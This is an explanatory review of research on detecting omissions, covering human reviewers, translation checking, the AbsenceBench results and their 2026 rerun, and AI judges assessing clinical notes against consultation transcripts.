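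The medical results are hardly more encouraging. In another 37 reviews, Bedi and colleagues gave the same three clinicians a tool that marked source sentences the summary had probably left out. The clinicians themselves highlighted 60.3% of omissions, up from 50.4% without the tool, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). They highlighted only about half of the sentences the tool had marked. Together, the clinicians and the tool marked 79.0% of omissions, but this figure includes those the tool marked and the clinician ignored. According to GPT-5's check of 70 edited summaries, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without the tool.

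Examples of typical errors may not help with omissions either. Shen and colleagues had six of their radiologists work in a condition that mirrored a model without examples, and another six in a condition that mirrored a model given six sample reports. The group with examples found 70% of all errors, and the other group found 59%. Nearly two-thirds of that difference came from left-right confusions and similar mistakes of position. The groups found 45 and 44 of a possible 72 omissions. Each group consisted of different radiologists, so the comparison is only suggestive.

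For a professional reviewer, deciding whether an absent detail belonged in the document can be as hard as noticing that it is absent. Bedi's clinicians had a tool that pointed to possible omissions, which should have helped a great deal if professionals overlooked omissions mainly because the missing items never came to mind. The clinicians still passed over many of the marked sentences. They may have ignored some real omissions, but they were also right to reject many of the suggestions, since only 17.7% of the tool's marks were omissions according to the answer key.

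## How can one test whether a reviewer notices what is missing?

The most direct test is to plant an omission in a sound document and see whether the reviewer notices. Researchers who plant the faults can choose omissions and errors of similar importance, which the study of doctors and AI-drafted replies did not do. A full test has seven steps:

1. Choose a reference, such as a source document or a written policy.
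2. List what the reference requires the work to contain.
3. Remove one item from a document that has everything on the list.
4. Check that the item is gone and that nothing else has changed.
5. Keep the intact version as a clean twin.
6. Plant comparable commissions in other copies as a control.
7. Give the reviewer one document at a time, and record how often it flags the faulty ones and how often it flags the clean ones.

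For the account-deletion function, the reference would be the policy that only owners and administrators may delete an account. The researchers would remove the permission check from one copy of the function, confirm that no shared code performs it, and make a second copy that keeps the check but has a wrong symbol in it. If a reviewer regularly flags the wrong symbol but misses the missing check, and doesn't flag the correct function, it is specifically weak at noticing omissions.

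### Deleting sentences from translations

In an early example, *Automatic Detection of Omissions in Translations* (Melamed, 1996) tested a program that looks for passages a translator has skipped. The program plots matching positions in the original and the translation on a graph. The line usually climbs steadily, but it runs almost flat wherever text in the original is missing from the translation.

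Melamed wanted to use real first drafts that a proofreader had corrected, but he couldn't get any. Instead, he deleted passages from the French version of some Canadian parliamentary debates, which exist in English and French. In each run he deleted 100 passages, either all as long as a typical sentence or all as long as a typical paragraph, and he did ten runs for each length.

Translators also leave things out on purpose. In one passage the program flagged, the translator had shortened "Why is the government doing this?" to "Pourquoi?" Deliberate omissions are rarely longer than a few words, so the program listed its suspected omissions from longest to shortest.

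Melamed assumed that a translator working down this list would give up after three, four or five false leads in a row, and counted only the omissions that the translator would have reached by then. By this measure, the program could help translators catch more than 90% of the missing paragraphs and over half of the missing sentences. The cutoffs are guesses, because no real translators took part, but Melamed was right to exclude correct warnings that a translator would never reach.

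The program also found omissions that Melamed hadn't planted, so a document treated as complete may already have gaps. Researchers had matched the sentences of these debates by hand and used the result as a gold standard. At one setting, the program flagged ten passages in the French half of one text, and five contained omissions by the original translators.

### Building an answer key from transcripts

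Fox and colleagues ran into the same problem when they built their set of clinical notes with planted omissions. Public collections pair recorded or simulated consultations with notes by clinicians, and researchers often treat those notes as the correct answer. Fox and colleagues had a language model compare 98 of these notes with their transcripts. Every note had at least one discrepancy that could change how a reader understood or treated the patient. Notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies in a British collection and 7.1 in an American one, and missing facts were the most common kind.

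The 100% figure is partly due to a single model applying a strict standard, and the British notes are deliberately terse. Even so, a reviewer who reported a real gap in one of these notes would have lost marks for a false alarm.

The researchers therefore built the answer key from the transcripts. A model that had not seen any note listed the facts that a complete note should contain, each with a supporting quotation. Three further checks tested for unsupported facts, misjudged importance and information from outside the transcript. A model then repaired the clinician's note to match the list, which produced the clean twin. Of the 98 repaired notes, 17 still failed the strictest check, and the researchers kept them with a record of the failures.

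To test whether the model's lists were complete, the researchers used consultations they had written themselves, along with their own lists of required facts. Working from the transcripts alone, the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the human lists and found 13 important facts that those lists had left out. But its lists were much longer, averaging 42.4 required facts per consultation compared with 24.1. The researchers then kept only the core facts, those whose absence would lead a competent clinician to call the note deficient, which reduced the averages to between 24.8 and 32.6, depending on the collection.

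### Checking that the fact is gone

Removing a fact from a note requires finding every place that states it. In this study, one model listed those places and another checked the list, correcting it for 419 of 1,791 facts. After the deletions, models from two families checked whether the fact still appeared anywhere, whether every deleted passage had stated it, whether the note had lost anything else, and whether the note still read naturally.

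Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove a fact from a note succeeded. Of the 55 failed notes, 29 still contained the fact in some form and 28 no longer read naturally, and some failed in more than one way. Some targets were also badly chosen. For example, "the past surgical and medical history" is several facts rather than one.

Fox and colleagues discarded the failed attempts, which kept the answer key accurate but made the remaining notes less typical. A fact is easiest to remove completely if the note states it only once, and real notes often repeat important facts. The researchers therefore also deliberately removed some facts only in part, and sorted all the omissions by how much of the fact survived. The table illustrates the three levels with an invented note that records a penicillin allergy twice.

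| Surviving trace | What the note still contains | Notes in the main test set |
|---|---|---|
| None (complete removal) | Nothing about the allergy | 150 |
| Fragment | "Rash in childhood", without the name of the drug | 86 |
| Restatement | No entry under "Allergies", but "allergic to penicillin" in the treatment plan | 57 |

A reviewer who passes a note with a restatement may have read it correctly and decided that the fact was there, so a low detection rate for these notes is harder to interpret than a low rate for complete removals. The set includes 45 cases in which the same fact is missing at two levels, to separate the effect of the trace from the effect of the fact.

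Even these levels are approximate. For each of 151 partial removals, the researchers meant to leave exactly one other mention of the fact in the notes, but in 71 cases the models that checked the notes found more than one.

### Grading importance and adding a control

A reviewer can reasonably ignore a trivial omission, so each omission in the test also needs a grade for importance. Fox and colleagues wrote a rubric with three grades. An omission is critical if another clinician might act differently because of it, or if it removes a protection such as an allergy warning. It is supporting if it only weakens the record, and peripheral if it has no plausible consequence. Graders who can't decide between two grades choose the lower one.

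Without the rubric, two models gave the same grade to 66% of the details they compared, which sounds respectable. But two graders who both use one grade very often will agree a lot by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa of 0.18, with observed agreement of 66%, implies that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement, since (0.66 − 0.587) / (1 − 0.587) is about 0.18. The models' agreement was only about 18% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

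Kappa rose to 0.66 with the rubric, but the graders and the sample also changed. The earlier figure came from two generations of one model family grading 171 matched details, while the later one came from two different families grading 683. On the original, harder comparison, kappa with the rubric was 0.50 to 0.56, so much of the improvement appears to come from the rubric. The rubric also made the models grade more severely. One rated 64% of details critical with it and 51% without it.

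Agreement between models doesn't show that their grades are right. The best outside check came from a clinician with no other role in the research, who graded 12 errors without seeing the models' grades. Nine grades matched, and the other three differed by one grade.

As a control, the test set has 202 notes with commissions, of which 95 contain an added statement and 107 an altered one. They don't closely match the omissions, because they come from an earlier version of the set and more of them are critical (at least 189 of the 202, compared with 151 of the 293 omissions). A reviewer might therefore do better on the commissions partly because they are more serious. But severity can't fully explain the results, because even on critical omissions the judges' best scores were much lower than on commissions.

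Chen and colleagues used a neater control in their study of answer keys, preparing each of 240 keys in three versions: the correct key, the same key with two wrong entries added, and the same key with two valid entries removed. They credited the reviewer only for naming the particular entry to remove or restore, and used the correct keys to measure the false-alarm rate.

### Scoring pairs and single documents

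In paired discrimination, the reviewer scores the faulty document and its clean version separately, and the researchers measure how often the faulty one gets the lower score. Ties count as half, so a reviewer that gives every document an 8 gets 0.5.

How ties are treated can change the result considerably. When Fox and colleagues combined eight scores from a judge instead of using one, the share of pairs in which the faulty note scored lower rose from 27% to 43%. But ties fell from 63% to 41% of pairs, so paired discrimination rose only from 0.585 to 0.634.

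AUC ("area under the curve") ignores the pairing. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty document scores lower than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties again counted as half. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold for flagging a document changes.

Single-document detection is closest to real use. The reviewer sees one document, without its twin, and either flags it or doesn't.

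A reviewer can have a perfect paired score and still be almost useless on single documents. Suppose ten complete notes receive scores from 1 to 10 because they differ in length, clarity and style. Removing the allergy from each note lowers its score by half a point. The faulty note scores lower in all ten pairs, so paired discrimination is 1.0. But the AUC is only 0.55, because the differences between notes are much larger than the effect of the omission. If a clinic flags every note that scores 5 or less, it will flag five of the ten faulty notes and five of the ten complete ones.

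Fox and colleagues therefore treat the paired score as an upper limit on what a judge could do. The best of their eight simple designs, which had a paired score of 0.634, flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones.

Even if a reviewer's detection rate is really higher than its false-alarm rate, most of its flags may be false in practice, because omissions are usually rarer there than in a test. Suppose a reviewer has a detection rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 6%. In a test with 500 documents that have an omission and 500 that don't, it would raise 200 correct flags and 30 false ones, so 87% of its flags would be right. If only 50 of 1,000 documents had an omission, the same reviewer would raise 20 correct flags and 57 false ones. Only 26% of its flags would be right, and it would miss 30 omissions.

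Melamed's impatient translator, who gives up after three false flags in a row, would have a 40% chance of stopping before reaching a real omission if they read this reviewer's 77 flags in random order.

### Omissions that nobody planted

Planted omissions may not resemble the ones that authors make by accident. The thresholds that Fox and colleagues set using planted omissions did not carry over to notes by commercial AI scribes. Natural omissions make a more realistic test, but nobody knows how many there are.

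In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) looked for errors of all kinds in 565 such notes. A language model searched every note twelve times, usually for one known type of error, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. Two other language-model reviewers checked the 5,898 most important, with instructions to reject any claim they could reasonably dispute. A third model settled disagreements, and 618 claims survived. This total excludes any error that no search proposed, so the resulting error rates are minimums.

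The total also depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. The researchers had one model check the same 1,295 claims under two sets of instructions. It confirmed 9.3% when told to reject whatever it could, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. Under the strict instructions, the reviewers confirmed only 6.1% of the claimed omissions, compared with 32.2% of the claimed errors in doses and measurements. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, they had rejected ten because the note stated the fact elsewhere. The same AI judge could therefore look much more thorough when measured against the strict list than against the lenient one.

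If two people review the same documents independently, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many omissions both of them missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later see how many of a second catch have marks. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, apply it to software inspections. The simplest formula, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, is:

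estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both lists

Suppose Anna finds 30 omissions in a set of notes and Ben finds 24, with 18 on both lists. Anna found 18 of Ben's 24, or 75%. If Ben's list is a fair sample of all the omissions, she probably found about 75% of the total, so the estimated total is 30 / 0.75, or 40. Together they found 36, which leaves an estimated four that both missed.

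This reasoning assumes that the notes don't change, that Anna and Ben work independently, that every omission is equally easy to find, and that both lists contain only real omissions that someone can match correctly between the two. The first condition is easy to meet, but the others are harder.

The assumption of equal difficulty is especially doubtful for omissions, because some missing facts may never occur to either reviewer. If the notes lacked another 20 facts of this kind, Anna's and Ben's lists would not change, and the formula would still give 40 when the true total was 60. Two AI reviewers built on the same model would probably share many such blind spots.

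Other problems push the estimate up. If Anna concentrates on missing medicines and Ben on missing symptoms, their lists will hardly overlap and the formula will give far too high a total. False alarms also raise the estimate, because one reviewer's mistake is unlikely to appear on the other's list. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, compare these false entries with the "ghost" animals that appear in wildlife counts when a DNA-testing error makes a known animal look new. If six of Anna's 30 omissions were false alarms that Ben didn't share, removing them would lower the estimate from 40 to 32.

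Matching the lists also takes judgement. Anna may write "no allergies recorded" where Ben writes "penicillin reaction missing", and somebody has to decide whether these are the same omission. Fox and colleagues used a model to group the 618 confirmed findings from their census of AI-written notes into about 265 distinct errors. Grouping the findings by the similarity of their descriptions instead gave between 352 and 529.

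A small overlap makes the estimate unstable. If Anna and Ben had only three omissions in common, the formula would give a total of 240, and with two it would give 360. *Estimating the Undetected Burden of Respiratory Syncytial Virus Hospitalizations in Adults*, which applied the method to two disease-monitoring systems, reports wide confidence intervals when few cases appear in both.

Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on inspections of software requirements. The estimates tended to be too low, and they were inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. They recommend a version that allows some faults to be harder to find than others. Their data covered faults of all kinds, and the bias could well be worse for omissions alone. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that little is missing, but a high one is a good reason to keep looking if the reviewers worked independently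 and raised few false alarms.

### Flaws that can spoil a test

The easiest flaw to spot in such a test is a detection rate reported without a false-alarm rate. One small model that Chen and colleagues tested proposed an average of 1.1 additions to answer keys that were already complete. A reviewer that does this will sometimes name a missing entry by luck.

A test without errors of commission, such as false statements, can't distinguish trouble with omissions from poor reviewing in general. Fox and colleagues cite a study by DeLucia and colleagues in which AI judges did little better than chance at assessing whether medical answers were complete. The study didn't test the judges on false statements, so they might have been just as bad at finding those.

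Researchers can also give away too much in the instructions. The prompt "One fact is missing from this note. Which one?" tells the reviewer that there is a gap, which may be the hardest part to notice. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, studied similar hints with six models and 123 passages that contained language errors. The four GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors when the prompt overstated the number of errors by two than when it understated the number by two. For one passage, GPT-4o reached the inflated number partly by flagging spaces that weren't there.

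In a follow-up with 83 of the passages, telling the models how many errors there were raised their average score for counting errors by 0.22, but their score for making the right corrections by only 0.04. Telling them only that the text had errors made little difference to the counts. These were visible mistakes, though, and a hint that something is missing might help more, because the reviewer would then know to look for gaps.

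Chen and colleagues found that model-written answer keys can have gaps. If a reviewer misses something that the key also omits, its score does not drop. This is more likely when closely related models write the key and take the test, since they may overlook the same things.

Fox and colleagues used models at nearly every stage. Their comparison with human lists is only partly reassuring, because it used consultations they had written themselves. Recordings of clinicians talking to actors caused much more trouble. With the first version of the instructions, the fact lists for 19 of 57 consultations still had serious faults after one round of revision, partly because the model had turned garbled speech into definite facts. The researchers had to rewrite the instructions, remove a misleading header from the transcripts and delete some disputed entries before they could use 53 of the 57.

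## Can language models find deleted text when they are given the original?

In early 2025, even the best language models missed or misreported many deleted lines when given the complete original. Later results are much better for poems and number sequences, though retries or programs that compare the two texts may account for some of the improvement. Omissions of this kind are the easiest to test because the tester knows exactly which lines were deleted.

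### How AbsenceBench works

Fu and colleagues built the main test, AbsenceBench, from poems, number sequences and code changes. The poems come from the Gutenberg Poetry Corpus and run from 100 to 1,000 lines. The number sequences are in ascending, descending or random order. The code changes come from the 20 GitHub repositories with the most pull requests. Each is a "diff", which marks added lines with a plus sign and removed lines with a minus sign, and includes some unchanged lines around them.

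The paper gives a total of 4,302 items, but the count Fu and colleagues published with the data is 3,278: 1,191 poems, 1,200 sequences and 887 code changes.

Fu and colleagues deleted about a tenth of the lines in each document and showed the model both versions. For the poems, they asked it to help a student who was reciting from memory and "may have missed some lines", which directed it to look for gaps. The two versions together averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which is short for these models.

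A reported line counted as correct only if it matched a deleted line exactly. The researchers added up the hits and errors across all items of one kind before calculating F1, then multiplied the result by 100. The table shows seven of the 16 results. There are 16 results for 14 models because two models were tested both with and without a "thinking" mode, which lets the model write out intermediate steps before it answers.

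| Model | Average | Poems | Sequences | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 71.2 | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 69.6 | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| o3-mini (thinking) | 60.7 | 65.0 | 78.1 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (thinking) | 30.4 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 |

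No model scored above 40.0 on code changes. GPT-4o scored 49 points below Gemini on poems but more than eight points above it on code. Fu and colleagues calculated no error bars, so small differences mean little, but this reversal is large enough to suggest that the code test measured something besides the ability to find deletions.

### Deleted lines and added lines

To check whether the models were simply bad at comparing two texts, Fu and colleagues tested three of them on copies with lines added instead of deleted. They added lines at about the same rate and asked the models which ones were extra.

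| Model | Poems, lines added | Poems, lines deleted | Code, lines added | Code, lines deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.5 | 73.5 | 97.1 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.5 | 30.2 | 92.1 | 31.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.5 | 32.8 | 86.2 | 29.0 |

On average, the models scored 56.9 points lower at finding deleted lines than at finding added ones. But the added lines came from a Harry Potter dataset, and the prompt stated this. A model can spot a line about Harry Potter in an old poem without looking at the original, but it has to compare the two versions to find a deleted line.

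In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the added lines less conspicuous. The team, which includes three AbsenceBench researchers, put invented clauses into contracts, invented code into code changes and invented word problems into collections of school mathematics. They concentrated on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku. All three found nearly all the additions to the code changes, but the team describes the deletion task as "far from ceiling". The gap therefore doesn't depend on the added lines coming from Harry Potter, although an invented clause may still stand out if it names a company that appears nowhere else in the contract.

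A stricter control would use the same pair of texts to test whether a model can find deletions and additions. A line missing from the copy is an extra line in the original, so researchers could swap the labels and ask what had been added. The comparison would be identical, so any difference in the scores would come from how the model handles additions and deletions. Neither team reports trying this.

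Fu and colleagues suggest that models fail at this task for completely different reasons than people do, but they tested no people, and people also have more trouble with absences in some laboratory tasks. They suspect that a model's attention mechanism has nothing to attend to where a line was deleted. Scores did rise when they marked each gap with a placeholder, but Fox and colleagues point out that a real reviewer who could place the marker would already have found the deletion.

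Tong and colleagues focused on damaged text, such as a scanned contract in which "international" has become "int er nation al". They put spaces inside words at eleven rates. Scores for finding deletions were lowest when the damage was moderate, and partly recovered when there was a space between every letter. The damage had less effect on scores for finding additions. A reviewer that compares scanned documents may therefore miss more deletions than we would expect from tests on clean text.

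### Longer texts, fewer deletions and more reasoning

Fu and colleagues also varied the share of deleted lines from none to half and looked at how three models' scores changed. Longer poems were clearly harder. A straight line relating length to score accounted for 55% of the variation in scores for poems, 19% for sequences and 8% for code changes. The effect appeared in texts under 5,000 tokens. Fu and colleagues say that when a model only has to find one planted sentence in a long text, length matters only beyond about 100,000 tokens.

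The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a higher deletion rate produces longer runs of missing lines, so a model that finds the start of a gap can keep copying from the original until it reaches a surviving line. Scattered single deletions interrupt the copying more often.

The scoring could produce the same pattern even if the model's ability stayed the same. Suppose a model finds 80% of the missing lines in a 100-line poem but wrongly reports 10% of the remaining lines as missing. If 50 lines are missing, it reports 40 correctly and 5 wrongly, and its F1 score is 84. If only 10 are missing, it reports 8 correctly and 9 wrongly, and its score drops to 59. Either way, the result is discouraging for real reviews, where an author is more likely to have dropped one line than a tenth of the document.

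Putting the instructions after the two texts instead of before them lowered the three models' scores on poems by 6 to 13 points, but barely affected their scores on code changes.

Fu and colleagues tested two models with and without thinking, and found that thinking raised their average score by 7.9%, or about five points. It took roughly 8,000 extra tokens per item, more than the original and the shortened text combined. The researchers suspect that the models were reproducing the original to find the gaps. Thinking did not improve Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on poems. Results were also mixed when Tong and colleagues tested newer models on contracts, most of which were damaged. Thinking consistently helped GPT-5.2 but did not help Gemini 3.0 Flash in most conditions.

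### The 2026 rerun

*Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores. Croissant Tasks is a format for describing AI benchmarks so that software can rebuild them. To test it, the researchers had AI coding agents recreate five benchmarks, including AbsenceBench. They ran two versions of AbsenceBench on all 3,278 items with Claude 4 Sonnet, one with prompts from the AbsenceBench paper and the other with prompts based on a Croissant description of the benchmark.

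| Material | Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking (Fu and colleagues) | Claude 4 Sonnet, prompts from the paper | Claude 4 Sonnet, prompts from the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 73.5 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Sequences | 91.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Code changes | 35.7 | 44.7 | 23.4 |
| Average | 66.9 | 81.1 | 74.0 |

These results took more than one attempt. Benjelloun and colleagues call their first full run "ungated", apparently because nothing checked the answers before scoring. Its pooled score across all three kinds of material was 71.3 with the paper's prompts and 58.6 with the others. The researchers attribute these scores to long prompts, which they say caused the model to stop following its instructions. They then split the items into batches of 80, checked that each batch came back with the right number of answers in the right order, and repeated some batches. The pooled scores rose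 to 96.1 and 91.6.

Claude 4 Sonnet produced both sets of answers, so a better model can't explain that rise. Checks on the number and order of answers don't reveal which lines are missing, so they may only have recovered answers that the first run had lost or attached to the wrong poem. In that case, the first run's scores were lower than the model could achieve. But the paper doesn't say how the researchers decided which batches to repeat, and they set no fixed limit on repeats. If they repeated batches because the scores looked low, the final figures are too high.

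The model may also have had help from a program. The paper describes separate "workers" that read prompts from files and wrote responses to files, but doesn't specify whether these workers could run code. The model scored perfectly on all 1,200 sequences under both sets of prompts, as a program would. A capable model might manage this without a program, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached 96.0 with thinking. The answers had a limit of 4,096 tokens, and the average poem is about 4,700 tokens long, so the model can't have found the gaps by writing out a typical poem in its answer.

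Even in the final run, which scored 98.6, the model made mistakes in at least a quarter of the poems, either missing a deleted line or reporting one that was still there. With the paper's prompts, it got every line right in 63.3% of all items, or about 2,075. Of these, 1,200 were sequences, so at most 875 of the 1,191 poems were entirely correct.

### Why the code scores may be too low

The rerun also shows that the main problem on code changes was that Claude 4 Sonnet listed too many lines. With the paper's prompts, it found 99.9% of the deleted lines in the answer key, but only 28.7% of the lines it reported were in the key. It listed an average of 13.1 lines per code change, while the key had 3.8. With the other prompts, which didn't tell it to concentrate on added and removed lines, it listed 26.1.

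Some of the extra lines may really have been missing. In two items in the preview on Hugging Face, which hosts the data, the shortened version lacks a line that the answer key doesn't list. In one, the missing line is an added line that opens a comment (`+ /**`). The key for that item is empty, so a model that correctly reported the line would lose marks. In the other, the missing line is an unchanged line with an opening bracket.

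Fu and colleagues say that they deleted only added or removed lines that occur once in a diff. In the two items, though, the deletions seem to include every kind of line, while the answer key lists only the changed lines that occur once. If this happened throughout the code changes, a model that found every deletion would have almost perfect recall and poor precision, as Claude 4 Sonnet did. Two items are too few to tell how common the problem is, and the paper's prompt told the model to ignore unchanged lines, so any of those it reported were the model's own errors.

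This weakens the evidence from code changes, including the large gap between deleted and added lines. The problem wouldn't affect the added lines, which had a separate answer key. The poem results are more reliable, because a score of 98.6 would be impossible if the key had many gaps.

The leaderboard on the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the top in June 2026. There seem to be no published AbsenceBench scores for the leading models of late 2026. The newest models with any results on this kind of task are the three that Tong and colleagues tested, so the low scores from early 2025 are weak evidence of what current models can do.

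### What a comparison program can do

A program can solve AbsenceBench by going through the original once and keeping its place in the copy:

```
place = 0
for line in original:
    if place < length(copy) and line == copy[place]:
        place = place + 1
    else:
        print(line)
```

If the original is 117, 121, 125, 129 and the copy is 117, 125, 129, the program matches 117 and then compares the next number in each. The original has 121 and the copy has 125, so the program prints 121 as missing. It then matches 125 and 129. It needs only one pass through the original and works equally well on a poem of a thousand lines.

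A model that can run commands could write this program or use a standard file comparison tool. Its score would then show that it had thought to use a program, but not whether it could find the gaps by reading. This hardly matters in practice, because anyone who has the original and expects an exact copy should run a comparison program, which is cheaper and more reliable than asking a model to read both versions.

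If the copy rephrases even one line, the program above will never match that line and will report every later line of the original as missing. Better tools resume matching after a mismatch, but they still report a rephrased line as one deletion and one addition. Neither kind of tool helps check a clinical note against its transcript.

Fu and colleagues restricted the benchmark to exact deletions, which made the answers unambiguous. They call it "merely a necessary bar" for models that will have to notice a missing step in an argument or missing evidence for a claim. Passing it may not even be necessary. A model could miss a deleted line because it lost track of its position in a long poem, yet still notice that a discharge letter mentions no medicines, because the second task depends on knowing what such letters contain.

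AbsenceBench also treats every deleted line as equally important, so a model never has to decide whether a deletion matters. Suppose a programmer removes the permission check from the account-deletion function. A comparison with the previous version will show the deleted line, but the reviewer must still work out whether the programmer made a mistake or moved the check into shared code. If the programmer never wrote a check, neither version will contain one and the comparison will show nothing.

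## Can AI judges find what a medical record leaves out?

AI judges can find some of what a clinical note leaves out, but they are much better at finding false statements. In the main experiment, judges had the consultation transcript but no correct version of the note. They usually recognised notes with an added or altered fact, but did little better than chance when a fact was missing. A second model did better on omissions, and a study of mental-health chatbots seems to show the opposite pattern.

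### How often AI-drafted notes leave things out

Several human audits have found that omissions are the most common error in AI-drafted notes. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from the study of patient messages, medical residents read scripted consultations to two commercial scribes. Reviewers found 127 errors, and omissions made up 54% of one product's errors and 83% of the other's. Fox and colleagues cite two more audits, in which omissions made up 76.3% of errors across five platforms and 86.3% of errors in notes that ChatGPT-4 wrote from transcripts.

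Summaries of patient records have the same problem. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 unsupported statements. The difference was much smaller in a study of GPT-4's emergency department summaries, where 47% had omissions and 42% had unsupported statements.

Omissions can make up a large share of errors even when most notes have none. In Taylor, Jost and colleagues' *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), physicians who assessed AI drafts from their own clinics reported accidental omissions in 18% of 356 notes. Fox and colleagues examined 565 notes by commercial scribes and confirmed omissions in 15.4%. Omissions were only 23.1% of the errors they confirmed, but the reviewers had rejected most claimed omissions because their instructions were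 strict.

Some of the confirmed omissions were serious. In one consultation, the patient answered the clinician's question about allergies, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. In another, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note gave the resulting advice without the diagnosis.

### Eight ways to ask a judge

Fox and colleagues tested their judges on 293 notes with a planted omission, 202 with a planted commission and 112 clean notes. They built eight judges by combining three choices:

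- The judge checked only that the transcript supported everything in the note (faithfulness), or also checked whether anything important was missing (completeness).
- It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10.
- It answered once, or eight times with the answers combined.

All eight used the same model from OpenAI's GPT family, and each judged every note in three separate runs. The table shows five of the eight. The middle columns give paired discrimination, where 0.5 is chance, and the last two columns show how often the judge flagged single notes.

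| Judge | Commissions (paired) | Omissions (paired) | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness, score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
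| Faithfulness and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Across all eight judges, paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 on commissions and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The lowest omission scores may partly reflect the judges' instructions, because four of them were told to check only whether the note was faithful to the transcript. A note that leaves out an allergy can still be faithful in everything it says, so a judge following those instructions should pass it. The other four judges are a fairer test because they also had to look for missing information. They scored 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions and 0.79 to 0.94 on commissions.

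Most of the judges' failures were ties. The judge that checked completeness and gave a single score usually rated both notes the same, and it preferred the note with the omission in only about 10% of pairs.

The gap was even clearer on single notes. The same judge flagged 58.7% of notes with a commission but only 4.7% of those with an omission, slightly below its false-alarm rate.

The yes/no judges that checked completeness caught far more omissions, but mainly because they flagged so many notes. At the 18% omission rate that Taylor's physicians reported, the version that answered eight times would miss over half of the omissions, and more than three-quarters of its flags would be false.

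A different threshold would not have fixed any of the eight judges, because their AUCs, which don't depend on the threshold, ranged from 0.503 to 0.575. None of them met Fox and colleagues' standard for usability, which requires that a judge flag at most 10% of clean notes and that its detection rate for omissions exceed its false-alarm rate by more than chance would explain.

### Other judges and a second model

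The weakness might have come from the simplicity of these eight prompts, so Fox and colleagues also tried more elaborate judges. One used G-Eval, a published method that scores a text on several qualities, and reached 0.568 on omissions and 0.890 on commissions. Their best single handwritten prompt, which included eight worked examples about omissions, reached 0.639 and 0.754. The researchers work at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools. Its own production judge scored only 0.518 on omissions, but its instructions said that omissions were not errors. The only judge that did better on omissions than on commissions first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the record, which is closer to a remedy than to an ordinary judge.

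Changing the model made more difference. Fox and colleagues gave two of the eight prompts, unchanged, to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its paired discrimination was 0.951 and 0.961 on commissions, and 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions, so the gap remained. But on single notes, the Gemini judge that checked completeness and gave one score flagged 19.9% of the notes with omissions and only 2.1% of the clean ones. With the same prompt, the GPT model had flagged 4.7% and 5.7%, respectively.

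Flagging every note that Gemini scored below a perfect 10 would have caught 44.9% of the omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 9.6%. Fox and colleagues identified this threshold after seeing the scores, and it depends on Gemini giving most complete notes a 10, which it might not do elsewhere. Even at the original threshold, Gemini met their definition of a usable judge, although it missed four in five omissions. Their finding that ordinary judges can't usefully detect omissions in single notes therefore applies to the GPT model they tested, not to language models in general.

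The comparison between the two models isn't entirely fair, because Gemini could reason a little before answering and the GPT model couldn't. Gemini's provider doesn't let users turn reasoning off completely.

### Which omissions the judges missed

Both models did best when the missing fact was important and every trace of it was gone. The table shows paired discrimination for the best of the eight GPT judges and for the Gemini judge that scored each note once.

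| Omission | GPT judge | Gemini judge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing left of the fact | 0.690 | 0.771 |
| A fragment left | 0.607 | 0.643 |
| A full restatement left elsewhere | 0.526 | 0.509 |
| Critical | 0.683 | 0.754 |
| Supporting | 0.586 | 0.614 |
| Peripheral | 0.568 | 0.590 |

The low scores for restatements may not be a fault, because the fact is still in the note. Fox and colleagues made 61 such notes. The surviving mention was under a different heading in 55 of them, but in 37 of the 61 it was in the assessment and plan, where a clinician who reads the whole note would probably see it.

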